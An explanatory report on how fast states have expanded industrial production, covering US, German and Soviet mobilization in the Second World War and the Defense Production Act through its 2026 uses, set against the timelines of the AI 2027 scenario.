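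In July 1942, shipyards took 105 days to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship, from laying the keel to delivery. Less than a year later they took just over 50 days, and before the war ended they took 40. In the First World War, a ship two-thirds the size had taken ten months.

This fall in building time, which came from experience with one design, let yards build more ships without new land. If every ship occupied a berth until it was finished, a yard with ten berths could complete about 35 ships a year at 105 days each and 73 a year at 50 days. The exact numbers would differ because ships left the berth at launch. Despite the faster building, by June 1943 a third of West Coast yards were behind schedule, and every production center there was short of workers.

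All three cases show that little of the American record involves refitted car factories. The Detroit arsenal and Willow Run used car companies' managers and methods, but both plants were built on undeveloped land. Aircraft makers' floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943.

Synthetic rubber, which Denain and Rivière include among their demand shocks, is a purer example of an industry built from scratch. Japan's advance cut quarterly imports of natural rubber from about 208,000 tons at the start of 1942 to 11,000 in the third quarter. Synthetic plants made only 8,000 tons in the last quarter of that year, but 122,000 a quarter at the end of 1943, roughly the prewar rate of civilian consumption. Output took two years from Pearl Harbor to reach that level, even though rubber was among the country's highest priorities.

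### Business or government

Historians still disagree about who deserves credit for the mobilization. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* gives it mainly to business leaders such as William Knudsen, the General Motors president who came to Washington in 1940 to advise on production, and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* and Maury Klein's *A Call to Arms* put more weight on the state, which paid for plants, allocated materials and regulated the companies it hired.

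A review of a book on Knudsen in Financial History (2012) presents the case from the business side. It says politicians wanted a certain number of planes and tanks by a certain date, while Knudsen thought it more important to build a network of contractors and subcontractors with good reason to keep expanding. The review credits his work from mid-1940 to late 1941 with the weapons the country had when war came. Harr's history for the aerospace trade association, in *Industry and World War II*, describes an equal partnership. It also credits the industry with guiding its own transformation, as one would expect from a trade association. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes companies' frustrations, including with agencies that had overlapping powers and kept changing priorities.

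The productivity figures support the view that managers and engineers mattered. Monthly output per aircraft worker rose from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labor in a B-17 bomber from 35,400 hours to 18,600 during 1943. Eleven established aircraft companies delivered more than 70% of the aircraft. Most of them had until recently built planes largely by hand, and no agency in Washington could have worked out the new production methods for them.

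Companies did not mobilize on their own. In 1940 and well into 1941, many small firms preferred civilian orders to aircraft work. The large aircraft makers resisted subcontracting because they feared it would create competitors, and the car industry kept making cars until the government stopped it. By 1941 the government was also paying for most new factories. Wilson and Klein explain the lag from decision to output better than Herman does, because public orders and public money created most of the capacity. The managers Herman credits had more influence on how much each factory made once it was running.

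### What made 1940 favorable

The United States started with an unusual amount of spare labor. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million people in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944, while employment outside farming rose by seven million. Employers in 1941 could often hire people who were out of work, so the government did not have to begin by taking workers from other industries. Shortages of machine tools, and later of skilled labor, still held many plants back.

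The electricity supply also had spare capacity. The government stopped work on all but the most urgent power plants in 1942, and generating capacity rose only 26% during the war. Utilities pooled their systems and sent power where factories needed it, and the country never had to cut consumption for lack of supply.

No enemy bombed the country's factories, and its car industry was larger than the entire industry of most countries. It employed more than 500,000 people and had tens of thousands of subcontractors. Military planners had also spent years surveying companies to find out what each could make, and more than 90% of the Army's negotiated ordnance contracts later went to firms on their lists.

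The weapons that the United States built in the early 1940s were simpler than modern ones. Lacey notes in slides on industrial mobilization that the F-35 fighter has 300,000 unique parts, and that it took three years to find new suppliers for the 1,000 parts that came from Turkey. He also estimates that a Ford-class aircraft carrier takes four times as long to build as an Essex-class carrier took in the 1940s. A humanoid robot may be closer in complexity to a car than to an F-35, so the comparison does not show that robots would be slow to make.

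Simpler planes still took years to develop. *The Production Record* lists the time from the start of design to the 500th delivery for twelve major combat planes. Six models begun before 1939 took an average of about four and a quarter years, excluding the B-17, which peacetime budgets had delayed. Five later models averaged about three years. The P-51 fighter was the fastest, at two years, while the B-29 bomber took four. Engineers had started on eight of the twelve before May 1940. Factories in 1942 mostly made existing designs, and a robot program would have the same advantage only if it had a proven robot to copy.

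### Lags from May 1940 and from Pearl Harbor

The table fills in the template for the American mobilization. The multiplier is for combat munitions, which totaled $1.5 billion in 1940 and $4.5 billion in 1941.

| Entry | Event | From May 1940 | From Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Request for capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, May 1940 | Start | 19 months before |
| First output, greenfield | First tank from the Detroit arsenal, April 1941 | 11 months | 8 months before |
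| Output in quantity | Aircraft at a rate of 29,000 a year, December 1941 | 19 months | Same month |
| Output in quantity | Aircraft at a rate of 65,000 a year, December 1942 | 31 months | 12 months |
| Peak, all munitions | November 1943, partly limited by demand | 42 months | 23 months |
| Peak, aircraft | 9,113 planes in March 1944 | 46 months | 27 months |
| Multiplier | Average annual growth to 1944 | 2.3x | 2.1x |

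The number of military aircraft doubled every year on average from 1940 to 1944. Their total airframe weight grew 2.6x a year, doubling about every nine months.

At the fivefold speedup in *AI 2027*, the 23 months from Pearl Harbor to the munitions peak would become four to five months, about as long as robot production takes to reach a million a month in the slowdown ending. The 42 months from May 1940 to the peak would become more than eight. The scenario's timing therefore fits the American record only if governments have already spent a year and a half placing orders and building factories when they announce their zones, as the United States had by December 1941. *AI 2027* describes no such preparation for robots.

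The slowdown ending allows three months for opening the zones, which looks less extreme. Chrysler and the Army took eight months to get from an agreement to a first tank in a new building, so three months would be less than three times as fast. But the arsenal was one plant making one product, and it took another year to deliver 2,000 tanks.

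## Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union: do authoritarian states mobilize faster?

The United States mobilized with quarreling agencies and carmakers that kept making cars for as long as they could. A government that can give orders might do better. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They also considered whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still reach industrial dominance first. In a November episode of Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

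The usual reasons for expecting such an advantage are political. *Regimes and industrialization* argues that autocratic leaders differ from democratic ones in their supporters, security worries and policy tools, and that all three differences favor a rapid buildup of heavy industry. For example, a dictator who faces no elections can hold down wages for years to pay for steelworks. The study uses 200 years of data from most of the world's countries and concludes that industrialization is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage. Faster industrialization does not necessarily mean faster growth in the whole economy. According to Knutsen's *Playing the long game*, the best recent evidence is that democracies grow faster on average.

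Long-run averages are a poor guide to an emergency. Germany and the Soviet Union are a closer test. The two dictatorships fought each other and had about the same number of people working in industry, construction and transport (18.6 million in Germany and 20 million in the Soviet Union), but their results were very different.

### Germany arms early

When Hitler came to power in 1933, millions of Germans were out of work, so for several years he could expand arms production without taking workers from other work. Between 1932 and 1938, national output rose by almost three times as much as military spending, according to *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988). From 1935 to 1939, Germany produced combat munitions worth as much as those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined.

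In 1936, Hermann Göring took charge of a Four Year Plan to make Germany less dependent on imports that an enemy could cut off. Its main projects were mines for domestic iron ore and plants to make oil from coal and rubber from chemicals. *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000) reports that these projects took 60% of German industrial investment from 1937 to 1939. But in August 1939, the high command complained that mobilization plans were complete only for steel, chemicals and synthetic oil, and that most manufacturing had none.

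The table below gives war shares from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, and weapon counts from his 2000 chapter. Raymond Goldsmith, a former US War Production Board official, estimated the munitions values in 1944 American prices. Each cell gives Germany first and the Soviet Union second.

| Year | War share | Munitions, $ billion | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Combat aircraft |
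|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 40% / 17% | 6 / 5 | 2,200 / 2,800 | 6,600 / 8,300 |
| 1941 | 52% / 28% | 6 / 8.5 | 3,800 / 6,600 | 8,400 / 12,400 |
| 1942 | 64% / 61% | 8.5 / 11.5 | 6,200 / 24,700 | 11,600 / 21,700 |
| 1943 | 70% / 61% | 13.5 / 14 | 10,700 / 24,000 | 19,300 / 29,900 |
| 1944 | about 75% / 53% | 17 / 16 | 18,300 / 29,000 | 34,100 / 33,200 |

Germany's war share rose by 12 percentage points in 1941, but the value of its munitions did not rise. Historians have argued about the reason since the 1950s.

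### The dispute over Speer

Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942. Over the next two years, German output of tanks and combat aircraft roughly tripled, and the total value of munitions output doubled. Speer's admirers called this a production miracle, a view he encouraged in his memoirs. But it raises the question of why the same dictatorship had produced much less in the first two and a half years of the war.

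Burton Klein and Alan Milward argued that Hitler chose to limit mobilization. In their view, he planned a series of short campaigns, each of which would end before Germany needed many new weapons, so that civilians could live much as they had in peacetime. They held that Germany had a "Blitzkrieg economy" and began to mobilize fully only after the attack on the Soviet Union failed.

Some labor statistics support this view. The share of German workers in the industries most closely tied to war was 14.1% in 1939 and 14.2% in 1943. German women's employment also barely rose, while in Britain it rose by 2.2 million. But many German factories switched from civilian to military work while staying in the same statistical category. The historian Richard Overy also pointed out that women already made up 36% of the German workforce before the war, more than their wartime peak of 33% in Britain.

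Overy argued that Hitler had intended total mobilization from the start and that his officials ran it badly. Civilian consumption fell significantly between 1939 and 1941, and Hitler demanded a steep rise in arms production. But by 1941, a munitions worker produced about a quarter less than in 1939. The aircraft industry took on 50% more workers but delivered only 15% more aircraft.

Overy put much of the blame on the armed forces, which wanted many specialized weapons and kept changing the designs. At one point, German industry was producing 425 aircraft models and variants, and the army had 151 makes of truck. Short production runs kept costs high and gave workers less practice at any one product.

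The shares of national income spent on the war support Overy over Milward. Germany spent 52% in 1941, about the same as Britain, which spent 53% and is not thought to have held back that year. Harrison wrote in 1988 that the German economy still had large untouched reserves even at the peak of its mobilization. Ten years later, he had changed his view of where that slack was, from household consumption to the arms industry.

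Adam Tooze, another historian of the Nazi economy, also rejects the Blitzkrieg thesis, but he doesn't think Germany missed a great opportunity early in the war. He attributes much of the later increase to factories that Germany had begun building before Speer took office, and to the steel and labor that went into them. Workers also needed less time to build each aircraft or tank as they gained experience.

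Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures for output and productivity and concluded that Speer and his statisticians had created the miracle by manipulating the original figures. In the revised series, armaments production expanded throughout, except in 1941, with no break in 1942.

Harrison reached a similar conclusion about the trend from different data. Growth after 1942 was little faster than from late 1939 to late 1940, so Speer's reforms at most returned production to its earlier path. The sharpest cut in the number of weapon types came in early 1944, when aircraft types fell from 42 to five. That was too late to explain the growth of 1942 and 1943, and only months before total output peaked in July.

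More workers are certainly part of the explanation. The number of foreign laborers and prisoners of war in German war production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce. The Nazi state had brought many of them to Germany by force and made them work under brutal conditions.

Overy and Tooze agree that Germany had committed the resources by 1941 and that the weapons came later. They disagree about how much of the delay better managers could have avoided. If Overy is right, a very capable planner might have saved Germany a year or two. If Tooze is right, much of the delay was the time it takes to build plants and train workers, which even a new minister with full powers could do little to shorten in the short run. The revised figures and the timing of the reforms make Tooze's account more convincing, although somebody could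 have stopped the waste caused by the 425 aircraft variants.

### The Soviet evacuation and recovery

Soviet officials had been making mobilization plans since the early 1930s and sent detailed versions to individual factories. Many civilian plants already made parts for weapons and could convert quickly. The defense industry's share of industrial investment rose from 3.3% in 1928–29 to more than 30% in the plan for 1941. Even so, the German invasion on June 22, 1941, surprised Soviet leaders, and the German army soon threatened much of the country's industry.

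The government created an Evacuation Council two days later. Workers took machinery out of plants in the west and loaded it onto trains for the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. Nikolai Voznesensky, the wartime planning chief, later reported that 1,360 large plants moved in 1941, most of them in the arms industry. This official count includes some plants that could not run when they arrived because they lacked workers or materials. Harrison thinks such failures were not typical.

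Much of the evacuation relied on local initiative rather than orders from the top. Local officials and managers moved some plants without permission from Moscow, and factories began converting to war work in the first days, when the leadership was giving little direction. People had peacetime mobilization plans and knew roughly what to do.

By Voznesensky's figures, Soviet industrial output more than halved between June and November 1941. National output in 1942 was about a third below its 1940 level, but the arms industry built almost four times as many tanks as in 1941. By the last quarter of 1942, about 18 months after the invasion, Soviet war production was within 5% of its wartime peak. German production did not begin to level off until 18 months later.

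The Soviet Union did this although its prewar output per industrial worker was perhaps 40% of the German level, and at best 80%. Harrison also finds no clear Soviet advantage in natural resources, forced labor or prewar planning, which leaves mass production as his explanation. In early 1944, Soviet factories made five types of artillery and 18 types of aircraft, compared with 26 and 42 in Germany. Eight factories built about three-quarters of all Soviet wartime aircraft, and one of them built 15,000 of a single model, the Il-2.

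This is an argument by elimination, and Harrison admits the evidence is incomplete. Outside the big factories, Soviet aircraft production was less uniform. The eight longest production runs averaged 11,000 planes each, but the other 62 averaged 900.

The administration behind these results was chaotic. Stalin put members of his war cabinet in charge of single industries, with Beria responsible for armaments, Malenkov for aircraft and Molotov for tanks. Each could get what his industry needed by decree, but for a long time nobody balanced their demands against each other or against the rest of the economy. By the end of 1941, the arms plants were safe, but there was too little steel, coal, electricity and transport, and too little food and housing for the workers. The government restored a rough balance by the end of 1942, about 18 months after the invasion. Harrison writes that the United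 States also took 18 months to sort out its war agencies.

The recovery left much less for Soviet civilians. If total output in 1940 is set at 100, about 83 was left for consumption and investment after military spending. In 1942, output was 66 and the military took 61% of it, which left about 26. Imports made up a little of the loss, and there were fewer people to supply in the territory the Soviet Union still held. But most of them had been poor before the war and had little to give up. The state moved farm workers into factories and the army, and soon had to send some people back to the farms because food was so short. Harrison doubts the country could have kept up the effort of 1942 for more than a year.

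Harrison estimates that the war killed 18 to 19% of the Soviet working population. The German figure is 9% and the British 1%. Most of the Soviet deaths resulted from the fighting and the German occupation, so the Soviet figure reflects the harm done by the war more than by mobilizing for it.

Foreign supplies helped relieve the pressure. Under Lend-Lease, which began in March 1941, the United States sent its allies weapons, food and equipment without immediate payment. According to lecture slides from the University of Warwick, the program freed Britain from its shortage of dollars. The Soviet Union's net imports, most of them Lend-Lease, came to 9% of its national income in 1942 and 18% in 1943. Foreign deliveries provided up to a fifth of its tanks in 1942 and, at their peak in late 1943, up to a quarter of its aircraft.

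Imports were still small in 1942, so they cannot explain most of that year's recovery. They eased the burden of the war effort more afterward. Military spending stayed at about three-quarters of net national income (output minus taxes on goods and the wear on buildings and machines) in 1943, but the part the Soviet Union funded from its own resources fell from 66% to 58%. American trucks and tinned food later helped the Red Army advance west.

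### Two dictatorships and two democracies

Harrison compares the shape of the buildup in each country by fitting an S-shaped curve to its war production before the peak:

*y* = *k* / (1 + e^(*a* + *bt*))

Here *y* is output as a share of the wartime peak, *t* is the time in years from the peak, and *k* is the ceiling that output approaches. *a* moves the curve earlier or later, and *b*, which is negative, sets its steepness. Output takes 4.4/|*b*| years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. For the Soviet Union, *b* is −1.32, so the rise takes 3.3 years.

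The table shows this measure beside the others. The figures for annual growth in munitions output come from Goldsmith's estimates. The dates of peak output come from Harrison, who puts the American peak in December 1943, not November.

| Measure | Germany | Soviet Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War share, 1940 | 40% | 17% | 44% | 2% |
| War share, 1942 | 64% | 61% | 52% | 31% |
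| Largest two-year rise in war share | 29 points | 44 points | 38 points | about 32 points |
| Growth of munitions a year, 1940 to 1942 | 1.2x | 1.5x | 1.6x | 3.7x |
| Growth of munitions a year, 1942 to 1944 | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.4x |
| Time from 10% to 90% of ceiling | No meaningful fit | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Entry into the war to peak output | 58 months | About 38 months, but within 5% after 18 | About 53 months | 24 months |
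| Munitions per member of the armed forces, 1942 | $900 | $1,100 | $2,200 | $5,400 |

The two dictatorships mobilized at different speeds. The Soviet buildup was steeper than the British and less steep than the American. German output rose so gradually that Harrison could fit the curve only by assuming that output peaked near the bottom of an enormous climb. The American multiplier is high partly because the United States started with almost no arms production, but Britain and the Soviet Union started from similar levels and grew at similar rates, although the Soviet Union had lost its main industrial regions to an invader and Britain had not.

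Authoritarian governments did decide to rearm earlier. In 1938, Germany spent 17% of its net national income on the military and Britain 7%, while the United States had hardly begun to rearm. Until March of that year, British defense policy was not supposed to interfere with normal trade. Hitler and Stalin didn't have to persuade voters to give up consumption in peacetime, which is the clearest advantage that regime type gave them. Motive also mattered, because Hitler was preparing to start a war and Stalin feared an attack. Once war came, Britain's share rose from 15% to 44% in a single year, a larger one-year increase than Germany ever made.

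The value of an early decision also depended on the judgment of the person who made it. Germany's head start would help only if it won before its enemies could mobilize, and Hitler squandered that advantage by attacking the Soviet Union and then declaring war on the United States.

Regime type only partly explains how much a state can extract from its economy. At their peaks, Germany and the Soviet Union spent a larger share of national income on the war than the democracies did, and Japan reached 76% in 1944, just before its economy collapsed. But Fascist Italy never got above 23%, because it depended on imported fuel and materials that it could no longer get. Harrison puts more weight on a country's income and its ability to hold its economy together under stress than on how tightly the state planned it. Britain was small and relied on imported food, but it still spent more than half of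 its national income on the war for four years.

The gap also shrinks after adjusting for foreign supplies. Germany took between 30 and 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and its war share looks higher because this plunder paid for part of its war effort. In 1943, Germany devoted 60% of its own net income to the war, the Soviet Union 58%, the United States 53% and Britain 47%. In 1944, the United States, at 54%, was slightly ahead of the Soviet Union. The burden on people was still unequal, since Americans could spend half their income on the war and consume more than before. Coercion mattered most where people had little left to give up, in Soviet villages and among Germany's forced laborers.

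Efficiency has the weakest connection with regime type, because the two dictatorships differed so much. Soviet generals accepted a few rugged designs in large numbers, while German generals insisted on variety and technical improvement. Harrison attributes this difference to policy rather than to the political system. Germany's dictatorship also lacked a single chain of command. Göring ran aircraft production, other officials ran military purchasing and the civilian economy, and Speer never gained control of labor.

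German machinery also does not fully explain the difference from the United States. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, counted the machine tools in both countries' metalworking industries and found similar types in different proportions. Before the war, output per worker in German manufacturing matched Britain's but was only about half that of the United States.

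The wartime figures mostly measure how fast a state can move existing workers and materials into arms production. Davidson and MacAskill are concerned with growth, and the earlier Soviet industrialization is better evidence of how fast that can happen. Between 1928 and 1940, the stock of buildings and equipment in Soviet machine-building and metallurgy grew more than eightfold, doubling about every four years. Investment in consumer industry, farming and housing stagnated by comparison, and millions of people starved after the state forced peasants onto collective farms. Few democracies would have tolerated such methods. The zone economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about a year, roughly four times as fast as Soviet machine-building and metallurgy did.

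## The Defense Production Act from Korea to the 2026 munitions orders

An American president who wanted to direct industry after AGI would probably start with the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed a stronger version of it in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. Today the law lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', pay for factories and bring competitors together, but it removes few of the obstacles to building a new plant.

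### What the surviving titles do

Title I covers priorities and allocation. An agency puts a priority rating on a contract, and the supplier must accept the order and fill it before unrated work. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin 2025), testimony from a Congressional Research Service analyst, explains that the government can also set delivery dates and rate the contracts between a main contractor and its subcontractors. A rated order for an armored truck can therefore lead to a rated order for its axles. Ratings have two grades, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders.

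The Pentagon routinely uses ratings, placing roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them at the lower grade. Civilian agencies use them after disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the 2017 hurricanes. A rating determines who gets the next batch of steel but does not increase the supply, so another customer has to wait. American officials ran into the same limit in 1942, when too many orders carried the top priority.

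The allocation power goes further, letting the president distribute materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defense requires. Before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential, and that meeting defense needs without such control would seriously disrupt civilian supply.

Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidize them, buy their products, install equipment in their plants, or promise to buy their future output. Suppose a company needs to sell metal at $2,000 a ton to pay for a new smelter but fears that the price will fall to $1,500. If the government commits to buying at $2,000, the company can borrow against that promise and build. The Defense Plant Corporation dealt with the same fear in 1940 by owning the factories itself.

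Before most Title III purchases and subsidies, the president must find that a product is essential to national defense, that industry won't supply it in time without help, and that Title III is the best way to get it. Congress must also approve spending more than $50 million on one shortfall. The president can waive these conditions in a national emergency, or if he decides that a shortage would severely harm defense, and recent presidents have done so regularly.

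Funding for the act has been modest for a mobilization. Congress put about $952 million into the DPA Fund, which pays for Title III, from fiscal 2010 through fiscal 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion from a single pandemic law.

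Title VII contains definitions and several powers, including one to demand information from companies. It also allows voluntary agreements, in which competitors plan together with the government's approval. For instance, two missile makers that depend on the same supplier of rocket motors could agree on whose motors it should make first. Coordinating this way could otherwise expose them to an antitrust suit, but the agreement gives them a legal defense.

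### What the act cannot do

Congress let four of the original act's seven titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Those four had allowed the government to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans.

In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. His lawyers considered the Defense Production Act's requisition procedure too slow, so he relied on his general powers as president, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in June. The act no longer authorizes requisitions, so a president who wanted to take over data centers, as in *AI 2027*, would need the owners' consent, another law or a very broad reading of the power to allocate facilities.

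The act also contains no general power to waive permits. A rated order can require a turbine manufacturer to serve one power plant first, but the plant still needs its environmental approvals and a connection to the grid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a bill in the previous Congress would have sped up federal permits for DPA projects, but it did not become law. Title I exempts employment contracts, so the government can direct a factory's output but cannot assign workers to it.

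Funding and priority also take time to increase capacity, because someone has to design the plant, order and install the machines, and get them to make an acceptable product. In the main American surges since 1950, this has taken anywhere from weeks to years.

### Korea

The act was used most ambitiously during the Korean War, when all seven titles were in force. The government could also reopen factories it had kept since 1945. American plants built about 2,700 military aircraft in 1950, 5,400 in 1951 and 9,000 in 1953. Output doubled within about a year of the act and multiplied by about 1.5 each year from 1950 to 1953, growing more slowly than in the early 1940s.

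Aluminum took longer because it needed new smelters. The government used purchase guarantees and fast tax write-offs to encourage companies to build them. National output rose by about 16% in 1951 and 12% in 1952, then by a third in 1953, more than two years after the act. By 1954 it was about twice the 1950 level.

Truman's officials wanted speed, but they also wanted spare capacity for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and they tried to build it without cutting civilian production as deeply as in the Second World War. The Korean War figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast the economy could have mobilized.

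### Armored trucks in 2007

Marines in Iraq asked for more than a thousand mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs, in February 2005. The Pentagon did not sign the first contracts of the main MRAP program until January 2007. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the program the department's highest acquisition priority that May, and it received a DX rating in June.

Monthly production rose from a handful early in the year to more than 1,000 in December. It reached that rate 34 months after the Marines' request, but 11 months after the first contracts and seven months after Gates's order, so most of the delay came before his order.

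Manufacturers already had suitable designs, some with South African origins, and truck makers such as Navistar could use existing plants and suppliers. The DX rating helped them get armor steel and tires ahead of other defense customers. This is probably the best case for the DPA as a way to speed up production, because the factories existed and were held back by inputs that other defense producers also needed. But the defense secretary was also willing to overrule the services, and Congress provided billions of dollars, so the rating's separate effect is hard to measure.

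### Ventilators and masks in 2020

General Motors and Ventec, a small ventilator company, were already working together when President Trump invoked the act against GM on March 27, 2020. On April 8 the health department signed a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators. GM converted part of an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, delivered the first machines in mid-April and completed the order at the end of August.

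GM took about three weeks to deliver its first ventilators and five months to fill the order. That is fast enough for any of the AGI scenarios, and GM did it with human managers. But it was building a proven design in an existing building, and it averaged only about 6,000 machines a month. The surge ended because of a lack of demand rather than a lack of industrial capacity. By late summer, hospitals needed fewer ventilators than officials had feared, and the government canceled parts of other companies' contracts.

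It is also unclear how much compulsion added. The two companies had announced their cooperation a week before Trump's order, so the order did not start the project. The contract did give them a guaranteed buyer and priority with suppliers, which they might not have had without the act.

3M's production of N95 masks, which filter fine particles, illustrates the difference between using idle capacity and building new capacity. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the company kept spare machines for an emergency. It started them in January 2020 and doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million masks a month by March, before the government used the DPA against it.

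Increasing output further required more machines. In May 2020 the government signed a $126 million contract with 3M for another 26 million masks a month, starting in October. The company's American output rose from about 35 million masks a month in March to 95 million at the end of the year, a doubling time of a little over six months. But the shortage was worst in the first months, when the government could use ratings only to allocate existing masks among hospitals and agencies.

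### Artillery shells since 2022

The DPA played a smaller part in expanding 155 mm shell production after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Army already owned several of the main plants and paid for most of the expansion through its ammunition budget and special funding for Ukraine. In a 2022 Ukraine law, Congress provided $600 million under the DPA to help makers of munitions and critical materials generally. The Army has spent almost as much on the Mesquite plant alone.

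A lack of legal priority does not explain Mesquite's failure to make acceptable parts, because orders for shells are defense orders that can carry priority ratings, and a rating could not have made unproven equipment work.

The table puts the surges side by side, with each lag counted from the decision in the second column.

| Surge | Decision | Output | Lag | Source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
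| Military aircraft, Korean War | DPA, September 1950 | Annual output doubled in 1951 | About a year | Existing and reopened plants |
| Aluminum, Korean War | DPA, September 1950 | Rise of a third in 1953 | More than two years | Mainly new smelters |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | First contracts, January 2007 | Over 1,000 a month, December 2007 | 11 months | Existing vehicle plants |
| GM ventilators | Presidential order, March 2020 | First deliveries in April, 30,000 by end of August | 3 weeks, then 5 months in all | Converted electronics plant |
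| 3M masks, first increase | Company decision, January 2020 | Worldwide output doubled by March | 2 months | Idle machines |
| 3M masks, later increase | Federal contract, May 2020 | Additional output due from October | 5 months | New machines |
| 155 mm shells, national total | Expansion orders, November 2022 | 40,000 a month, summer 2024 | About 20 months | Mainly existing plants |
| 155 mm shell parts, Mesquite | Order, November 2022 | None to specification by March 2026 | More than 40 months | Greenfield plant |

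In most of these cases, existing, idle or converted plants delivered in quantity within about a year. Output that depended on a new smelter or forging line took more than two years or has not arrived. The product matters too, since a mask machine is much simpler than a shell factory.

### The actions of 2026

In April 2026, Trump signed a series of Title III determinations on energy, covering grid equipment and the transport, processing and storage of natural gas. The Congressional Research Service reports that every April energy determination it examined under Section 303, which allows purchases and subsidies, waived the usual findings and the $50 million limit.

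A determination is only a legal step. An agency must still choose projects, sign contracts and pay for them, and companies must then get the equipment built. Some of that equipment, such as large transformers, already has a long waiting list.

The administration turned to funding for grid, pipeline and refining projects in October. On October 22 Trump signed another determination, on petroleum production, refining and logistics. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes it as authorizing purchases, commitments and financial support, again with the statutory requirements waived. The determination named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). In the template used for the other cases, these energy actions have decision dates but no output yet.

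The munitions order used Title VII instead. Trump signed the memo on June 11, during a war with Iran that had used up large stocks of missiles. In April, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States might have used more than half its inventory of four critical munitions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress that replacing the munitions could take "months to years", although he later denied that there was a crisis.

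The memo lets Hegseth set up voluntary agreements with arms makers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said he had been working on such an agreement since around September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also reports nine months of preparation.

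Officials took nine months to get from the idea to permission for companies to start talking. FEMA's pandemic voluntary agreement on medical supplies was faster but still slow for an emergency, taking effect only in August 2020. More capable AI could draft the documents in minutes, but it is less clear that it would shorten the consultations with companies and antitrust officials, who have to decide what competitors may tell each other.

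Like the energy determinations, the memo does not itself increase production. In the talks, companies may find, for example, that two weapons need the same scarce chemical, and the Pentagon could then pay for more of it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the DPA, more than twice what Congress had provided since fiscal 2020. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

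The administration can invoke the Defense Production Act on its own, but it needs Congress for funding. Congress had not settled the Pentagon's 2027 budget by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that $47 billion for munitions and $113 billion for the defense industrial base depend on a separate spending bill, which Republicans planned to pass on a party-line vote. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January.

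### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. Congress did not renew it before September 30, 2025, and most of the act lapsed until mid-November. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes the loss of authority over priority ratings as the most widespread effect for contractors. Title III financing was also uncertain, according to Inside Government Contracts.

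The lapse was embarrassing but not disastrous. Congress had let the act expire once before, from October 1990 to August 1991, and the United States fought the Gulf War during that gap. The government used other laws to demand priority for military orders, and Congress later renewed the DPA retroactively. A short gap does more harm to companies deciding whether to build a factory based on a federal promise.

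In November 2025, Congress extended the act to January 30, 2026. It later approved another extension to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then moved the deadline to December 11, 2026, when most of the act will expire unless Congress acts again (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on September 2.

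The same stopgap law bars the Pentagon from using its funds to start making new items or to raise production above 2026 rates, with some exceptions. These restrictions are standard when Congress has not passed a full budget. Here they limited the money the president could use to expand arms production, even though the law preserved his power to do so.

Four sections of the act never expire. One covers voluntary agreements, so after a lapse the Pentagon could continue its munitions talks but could not issue new ratings under the act. Another forbids wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them.

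### The case for and against the act

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents now use a law meant for wartime mobilization as a general tool for intervening in the economy. In his view, administrations of both parties use an ever wider definition of national defense to subsidize the industries they favor.

The act defines national defense broadly, including energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Biden administration used the act for clean energy technologies and infant formula, and the Trump administration has used it for oil and gas. In July 2025 the Pentagon used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, although the act does not explicitly mention buying shares. A future president could probably fit robots or AI data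 centers into the definition without a new law.

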